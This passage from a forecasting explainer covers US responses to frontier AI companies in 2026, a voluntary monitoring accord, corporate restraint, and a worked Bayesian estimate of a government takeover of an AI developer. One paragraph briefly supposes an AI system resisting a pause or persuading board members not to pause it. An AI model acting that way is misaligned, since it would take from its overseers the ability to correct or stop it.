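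In the Intelligence Rising games, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI, though some paused at an earlier stage. No company has yet reached the final stage, so the pauses don't contradict that finding, which remains untested.

### Washington's response

President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. According to iDNES.cz (2026), he does not share the fear that AI could escape control, and he says that nobody can slow its development. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes an October interview in which Scott Kupor, a senior official, gave the usual reason, that adversaries would carry on if the United States slowed down. A leader in Tan's model would reason the same way if he were certain that his rival would race. But Trump had opposed AI regulation since his first day back in office, so a forecaster could have predicted his response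 equally well without a model by expecting him to go on as before.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company would monitor its models during training and use, and a second internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An outside auditor would review both, and a committee linked to the board would supervise everyone. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. The Azerbaijani news agency Report notes in *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026) that the measures could later become law.

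The same day, Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Forecasters should avoid questions that resolve when the US government announces that a company has built superintelligence, because the government might now use that term for a chatbot.

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump created a group of officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Kupor as vice chair. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) says that at its first meeting the group asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of AI models.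 Kupor has said that the government should be able to check companies' claims for itself, which goes further than the accord.

The Justice Department announced an AI task force on 5 November. Under a memorandum described by the National Law Review, the task force is to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges. That could produce better cases, but it also tends to slow investigations and gives a company's lawyers another office to appeal to. The task force absorbs a group the department had set up to challenge state AI laws.

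Two days before that announcement, Democrats had won both houses of Congress. The House win was predictable from past midterms, since the president's party had gained House seats in only three of the 26 held from 1922 to 2022. The Senate win was a surprise, and WSVN's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that Republicans had originally thought their majority there was safe. It also reports that Trump promised to veto Democratic bills. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, in which opponents block a vote by prolonging debate, and overriding a veto takes 67. According to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026), an early count gave the Democrats 54 seats with two undecided. Strict AI laws therefore still need Republican votes, even if Trump is willing to sign them, but committees can issue subpoenas without Republican help once the new Congress meets in January.

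Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker promise about their board committees, saying only that they "will aim" to have them meet by 31 January.

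The best earlier evidence on such promises comes from similar ones that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. They averaged 53 per cent overall and 17 per cent on protecting their models from theft. A forecaster could reasonably expect most of the six to name an auditor on time, because failure would be obvious, but expect much less of promises that outsiders can't check.

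### Caution or commercial advantage

The main argument that the companies' restraint is sincere is that they made commercial sacrifices for it. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business when the Pentagon blacklisted it, and it could have ended the dispute by dropping two sentences from its terms. OpenAI gave up a product launch in a market where rivals release new models every few weeks.

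Each of these acts also has a commercial explanation. To avoid lawsuits, a company might withhold a model that strays beyond its instructions. Outside audits are easier for a company with thousands of staff than for a new competitor, and a slower industry benefits whichever company is ahead. Talk of dangerous power may also attract investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the stock market in November, two months after Amodei's essay, so refusing the Pentagon did not ruin the company. But Amodei couldn't have been sure of that in February.

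There is also evidence against taking promises of restraint at face value. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, but its president spent his own money that year on a campaign against strict ones. A company's statement may therefore not describe what its most powerful people want.

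The most useful evidence would be a case where caution conflicted with profit. If a company held back a model for six months while a rival released a similar one and took its customers, commercial advantage would be a poor explanation for the delay. Anthropic now faces this kind of test regularly because it has a share price, and its directors will have to explain any long pause to investors who are losing money.

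The details of a company's offers also help show whether they are sincere. A firm that only wanted good publicity could get it from an evaluator it chooses, pays and can silence. It would be unlikely to agree to one who can publish without permission or delay a release, because that evaluator could do it real harm. Similarly, a sincere proposal for a law should place its heaviest duties on the company that wrote it, and that company should keep supporting the bill after an amendment exempts its smaller rivals.

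Private records may be the most revealing evidence. In the 2017 emails, the founders of OpenAI argued about personal control, which nobody could have guessed from their public announcement. A subpoena might turn up a memo from August 2026 saying that a pause would be worth its $500 million cost, or one saying that the model wasn't ready anyway.

Some forecasts don't depend on whether an executive is cautious or calculating. For example, either kind would probably hire an auditor by 31 December. The difference matters more for forecasting what a company will do if it is behind, its competitors refuse to slow down, and its own tests look bad.

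### Expectations and results

| Source of the expectation | What it led one to expect | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stigler, 1971 | AI companies will seek rules that favour them | They spent heavily, but on opposite sides | Partly passed |
| Selectorate theory, 2003 | A leader survives if he keeps his essential supporters | Staff and Microsoft brought Altman back | Weak pass |
| Powell, 2006 | Partners reject a promise to give up control later | OpenAI's other founders refused Musk's terms | Loose pass |
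| Armstrong and colleagues, 2013 | Close and hostile rivals abandon precautions | Companies paused some training | Failed in its strictest form |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Its research will be free from financial obligations | It took investors and restructured | Failed |
| Altman, June 2023 | The board can fire him | It did, and he returned within five days | Passed in form only |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | A US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | No takeover so far | Open |
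| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024 | Nobody delays the most advanced AI at the last moment | No company has faced that choice | Untested |
| Forethought, April 2025 | Leaders press for obedient AI | The Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" | Passed |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Companies keep about half of their voluntary promises | First deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 | Open |
| Tan, May 2026 | A limited disaster does not slow the race | OpenAI paused twice, once with no end date | Undecided |
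| Morse, November 2026 | The full court rehears Anthropic's case | No decision by 4 December | Open |

Almost none of these sources gave a probability, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them. The expectations that matched later conduct were mostly vague. Powell and Stigler were right about how people would tend to act, but neither could have told a forecaster in 2016 which founder would leave or which candidates would get the money.

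### Why present systems are a weak test

OpenAI's employees could bring Altman back because the company was worth very little without them. If AI systems had been doing most of the research, 700 resignations might have been only an inconvenience, and the board's decision might have stood, or Altman might have ignored the board. The episode shows how much staff can do while a company needs them, but the capability gap could end that need.

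The prize today is also smaller than in the racing models. A company that releases a model late still finds customers, and the Pentagon could do without Claude for most purposes or buy something else. People are easier to restrain when they have less to lose by falling behind. An executive who believed that the next training run would decide who governed the world might not wait two weeks after an accident. She might also be much more frightened of the accident, so it isn't obvious whether today's conduct would lead us to expect too much restraint or too little.

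Today's overseers can usually still correct their mistakes, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face. Pausing a system is attractive when the pause is certain to work. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to pause a system that might resist, or one that had already persuaded half the board not to pause it.

These cases are few and closely connected. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Amodei appear repeatedly, all of the contests are American, and one person's temperament could account for several of the results. Americans cite China's leaders as the reason for not slowing down, but those leaders have no other role in these cases.

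## Combining the evidence into a probability and revising it

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the probability that a national government will take operating control of a frontier developer by the end of 2028. She first has to decide what would count as operating control, because governments can come close to it without taking over. She can then start from a base rate, adjust it for recent events, and allow for the chance that past cases are a poor guide. The inputs below only illustrate the method.

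### What would count

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report from the think tank IAPS, says that a government leads an AI project only if it both decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model to use as it sees fit. The forecaster can adapt this test by counting a government as having operating control of a company if, for 30 consecutive days, it or its appointee has legal authority to decide both whether the company trains its most capable models and who may use them. These decisions must not require the consent of the company's board or chief executive.

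The question runs from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028 and covers ten companies, named in advance, and their successors. A published order, statute, court record or company filing settles it, so the question would resolve "no" if a takeover stayed secret.

| Event | Would it count? |
|---|---|
| The president gets daily reports on a training run and can order it to stop | No, because the company still decides who uses the model |
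| A law makes a company hand over a copy of any model with military uses | No, because the company still decides what to train |
| A state investor buys 1 per cent of a company and gets a board seat, as happened at a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 | No, because the other directors can outvote it |
| A company joins a national project whose government director must approve every large training run and every customer | Yes |

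Owning shares in a company does not by itself give a government operating control. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the US government has bought into 40 companies in a little over a year and is the largest single shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, with 9.9 per cent. *Automatic for the people?* (Dolan) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take 50 per cent of the big AI companies. Even with that stake, it would not have operating control unless it used its votes to take over the two decisions.

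Pressure without formal authority is harder to classify. In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia and got his job back 11 days later, after President Trump called into a board meeting to argue for him. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia* describes a report that officials had also discussed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct companies' production, as leverage. A Pentagon official denied this, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*. If the same thing happened at OpenAI, the question would still resolve "no", because the board would have made the decision. A president might get most of what he wanted from a company through such pressure, so a forecaster who worries about informal control needs a second question to cover it.

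### The arithmetic

Suppose the base rate for a government taking over at least one of the ten companies is 2 per cent a year. The chance of two years without a takeover is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96 per cent, so the chance of a takeover within two years is about 4 per cent.

Next she considers the news of 2026. Early in the year the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which Fortune, in an article quoted on SoylentNews, called "a sort of soft nationalization". Officials also held preliminary talks with AI companies about buying shares. But the White House settled for a voluntary accord with the companies, and Trump has refused to slow them down. Suppose she would expect to see this mixture of news 60 per cent of the time if a takeover was coming and 20 per cent of the time if not. The news is three times as likely if a takeover is coming, so she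 multiplies her odds by three. Odds of 4 to 96 become 12 to 96, a probability of about 11 per cent.

Finally, she sees a one-in-five chance that past cases do not apply, perhaps because highly capable AI gives officials motives and options that no earlier government had. In that case she puts the chance of a takeover at 30 per cent. She has already taken the year's news into account in choosing that figure, so she does not triple it. Her answer is

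0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 30% ≈ 15%

She should then change one input at a time, across the range she finds plausible, and leave the others alone.

| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate per year | 2% | 0.5% to 5% | 8% to 26% |
| How much likelier the news is if a takeover is coming | 3 times | 1 to 6 times | 9% to 22% |
| Chance that past cases do not apply | 20% | 5% to 50% | 12% to 21% |
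| Chance of a takeover if they do not apply | 30% | 10% to 60% | 11% to 21% |

The base rate affects the forecast most, so if she has another day to work on it, she should use it to study past takeovers. The forecast would be about 1 per cent with all four inputs at the low end of their ranges and about 50 per cent with all of them at the high end. Six of the 15 percentage points come from the last step and would remain even if no government had ever taken over a company. A reader who thinks AI changes nothing about how governments treat companies should dispute that step rather than the steel mills.

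### What panels and markets estimate

She can now compare her result with other people's. The IAPS report describes a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy considered the first AI system that makes AI research ten times faster. Assuming that someone in the United States would build it by 2035, they gave an average chance of 34 per cent that a government-led project would build it. The forecasters averaged 28 per cent and the experts 40. Most of the 34 points came from a consortium of several laboratories (14) or a single willing contractor (9). Only 4 came from nationalisation partway through the work and 3 from legal compulsion, the two routes closest to a hostile takeover. If there was a government-led project, participants gave a 46 per cent chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it.

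The organisers had also collected 35 past American innovations. The government had led 23 per cent of the notable AI developments among them and 78 per cent of the megaprojects, so even within this set the base rate of government leadership depends on the reference class. The government had not nationalised a private laboratory's project midway in any of the 35 cases, but with so few cases this is only weak evidence that it won't do so with AI.

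Estimates on prediction platforms vary widely. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) has nearly the same deadline as the worked example. Octagon AI gives the price of a contract on Kalshi, where people bet real money on events. Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, has narrower questions such as *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* Only two people had answered Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?*, which makes its estimate far less reliable than one from a question with many forecasters.

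| Platform | Event | Estimate | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, November 2025 | US government controls a US AI company or project before 2029 | 20% | 82 forecasters |
| Kalshi, June 2026, from Octagon AI | US government takes "operational control" of a private AI company or project before 2030 | 40% | 419 contracts traded |
| Manifold, April 2026 | US government controls Anthropic by the end of 2027 | 14% | 4 traders |
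| Metaculus, undated | "Hard nationalization" of any frontier AI company before 2030 | 40% | 2 forecasters |

These periods differ, but if the risk is spread evenly over time, the 20 per cent on Metaculus becomes about 13 per cent for 2027 and 2028 alone, and the 40 per cent on Kalshi becomes about 25. Both questions count control of a "project", which a government could take over without taking the company, but they leave out China and every other country. The Kalshi price deserves less weight than the Metaculus figure because it fell by nine points on 16 April 2026 and regained them two days later for no known reason. Such swings are common when few people are trading. The inputs in the worked example are only illustrative, so their rough agreement with Metaculus is not evidence that they are right.

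Experts' record of forecasting AI is a reason for caution. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts typically expected a system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2030, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, expected it in about 2035. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute now surveys both groups regularly. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent test results that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Yet in its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert did not expect AGI until 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it arrives this century.

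Correcting for this means allowing for faster progress, which could raise or lower the takeover forecast. Five people at the IAPS workshop thought legal compulsion would be more likely if an adversary had very advanced capabilities. Four thought the government would be too slow to have its own project ready if the system arrived within a few years.

### Two reports

Suppose that in March 2027 the White House publishes an order placing a federal officer inside a frontier developer to approve every large training run. That meets half of the definition. The forecaster thinks she would see such an order in 24 per cent of cases where a takeover follows before the deadline and in 4 per cent of cases where none does. The order is therefore six times as likely if a takeover is coming, so her odds go from 15:85 to 90:85, and her forecast rises from 15 to 51 per cent. If a court suspended the order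 a week later, she would lower her forecast much of the way back towards 15 per cent.

Suppose instead that a retired defence secretary publishes an essay urging the government to nationalise AI companies. People write such essays whether or not a takeover is coming. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) made a similar case in August. If the forecaster thinks another prominent essay is 90 per cent likely when a takeover is coming and 80 per cent likely when one isn't, seeing it raises her forecast from 15 to less than 17 per cent. The same essay from the serving defence secretary would deserve far more attention, because he could act on it.

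The effect of dramatic news on forecasts can also fade quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts that when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, traders' estimate of what the company would be worth when it went public dropped from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. The traders may have learned something reassuring in between, but a forecaster working on a two-year question rarely loses much by waiting a day before revising.

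She should also revise her estimate when nothing happens. If she had spread the risk evenly over 2027 and 2028, and 2027 passes without a takeover or any sign of one, her estimate should fall from 15 per cent to about 8. It should fall less if she had expected most of the danger in 2028.

### Common errors

Forecasters often mistakenly multiply the probabilities in a long chain of steps as if the steps were independent. Suppose a takeover requires that officials become alarmed, the president signs an order, the company gives in, the courts allow it and the arrangement lasts 30 days. If each step has a 60 per cent chance, multiplying the five gives about 8 per cent. But a president alarmed enough to sign the order would also push hard for the remaining steps. If the first step still had a 60 per cent chance but each later one had a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the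 result would be about 39 per cent. A sign of this mistake is that the forecast drops whenever somebody splits a step in two. Long chains can also leave out other routes to the same result, such as a bankrupt company asking the government to take it over.

The IAPS workshop checked for errors of this kind by asking participants for an overall probability and a separate one for each of five routes, then comparing the overall figure with the total for the routes. The two figures matched exactly for seven of the 11 participants, differed by one percentage point for three, and differed by eight points for one.

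Vivid scenarios cause the opposite problem, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less likely. A forecaster has made this mistake if she gives "a takeover after a Chinese cyberattack" a higher probability than she gave "a takeover" the day before. Manifold's market *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* rose 15 points on the day Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. The essay's arguments may have justified some increase, but it reported no government decision, and 15 points is a large response to a prediction by someone outside government.

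A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice when she learns of related events one at a time. The threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, the blacklisting and the court rulings are all part of one dispute. If she tripled the odds for each, her forecast would rise from 4 per cent to 53 per cent. To catch this mistake, she can ask whether the second event would have surprised her once she knew about the first. Estimates from forecasting platforms can also lead to double counting, because the people who made them have seen the same news. She can average her forecast with theirs, but she should not multiply the odds again as if their estimates were new evidence.

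Another error is to assume that everyone wants power. A sign of this error is that every actor in the forecast has the same motive and nobody turns down control. A government might not want to run an AI company, because it would have to pay for it and take the blame for its accidents. Four participants in the IAPS workshop thought the US government would rather support private companies than lead. Some executives may also want less control than outsiders suppose. Altman has said it long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he also thought nationalisation unlikely. He may have been saying what officials wanted to hear.

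Forecasters also tend to assume that today's leaders will stay in place. A proper name in the reasoning, as in "Trump would never allow it", is a sign of this assumption. For this question, assuming that Trump stays is safer than usual, because the next president takes office on 20 January 2029, three weeks after the deadline. But other leaders will change. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will investigate the technology companies' dealings with the administration. If each of the six chief executives who signed the White House accord had a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one had left by the end of 2028 would be 72 per cent. Huang resigned in November 2026 and was back before December, and few people would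 have predicted either event in October.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

IAPS warns that overconfident claims about an imminent American government project could lead other countries to start their own, setting off an arms race. The size of this effect depends on who reads the forecast. Suppose the chance that China starts a crash programme would be 10 per cent if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in an influential American forecast of that programme adds 0.8 of a point, because Chinese officials take it as a sign of what Americans are planning. If the forecaster publishes 10 per cent, the true chance becomes 18 per cent. If she corrects her forecast to 18, it becomes about 24. Only a forecast of 50 per cent would still be correct after she published it. If each point added only 0.3, that figure would be about 14 per cent.

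Some forecasts make themselves less likely to come true. A company that reads it has a 40 per cent chance of a takeover may admit government inspectors in time to prevent one. Suppose the chance would be 40 per cent if no forecast were published, and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers it by half a point. A forecast of about 27 per cent would then match the chance that remained after publication. A forecaster who published 40 per cent would lower the chance to 20 per cent and could expect a slightly worse Brier score than if she had published 27, even though her warning had reduced the risk.

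A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. This hardly matters for most forecasters, because no minister will read their work, but it matters more for an intelligence agency or an AI system that many officials consult. If leaders in Washington and Beijing each asked similar systems whether the other side was about to race, and the answer was "probably", both could start racing because of it and then think the forecast had been right.

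A forecaster with influential readers can say whether her probability assumes they have read the forecast. She can also publish conditional forecasts, such as a 60 per cent chance of a Chinese crash programme if the United States announces one and 10 per cent if it doesn't. American officials can then see that much of the danger depends on their decision, which they couldn't see from a single figure. She shouldn't exaggerate a risk to prevent it, or play one down to keep people calm, because readers who noticed would discount her next warning.

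### When to give a range, and when to give no number

The workshop participants gave ranges as well as single probabilities. IAPS asked each of them to imagine an ideal forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain that forecaster's answer. The average range was 11 to 61 per cent, and it did not narrow after three hours of data and discussion. Two of the most sceptical participants became less certain, and one of them widened their range from 2 to 16 per cent to 0 to 35 per cent.

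A range is most useful when someone has to make a decision. Suppose a company could spend $10 million now on a plan that would save it $200 million in a takeover. The plan is worthwhile if the chance of a takeover is above 5 per cent. The forecaster's range of 8 to 26 per cent, from varying the base rate, lies entirely above that, so the company can go ahead without knowing which end is right. If the plan cost $30 million, the threshold would be 15 per cent, which is inside the range, and she would have to say that her evidence does not settle whether the plan is worthwhile. She should still record a single number beside the range so that she can score it later.

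A forecaster should sometimes decline to give a probability. If nobody could ever settle the question, as with "Will AI make governments too powerful?", a probability would mean nothing. If equally sensible assumptions lead to probabilities of 2 per cent and 80 per cent, as they might for who will control superintelligence in 2040, a single figure would mislead anyone who saw only that figure. She might also keep a forecast private if publishing it would make the event much more likely.

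Uncertainty alone is a poor reason to decline to give a probability, though. IAPS points out that when experts and professional forecasters cannot agree, a reader's own intuition is even more likely to be wrong, and a minister who receives no number will usually act on a guess. If the forecaster still declines, she can say what would change her mind, such as a published order stating who may stop a training run, or a few years' record of how governments have used such powers.
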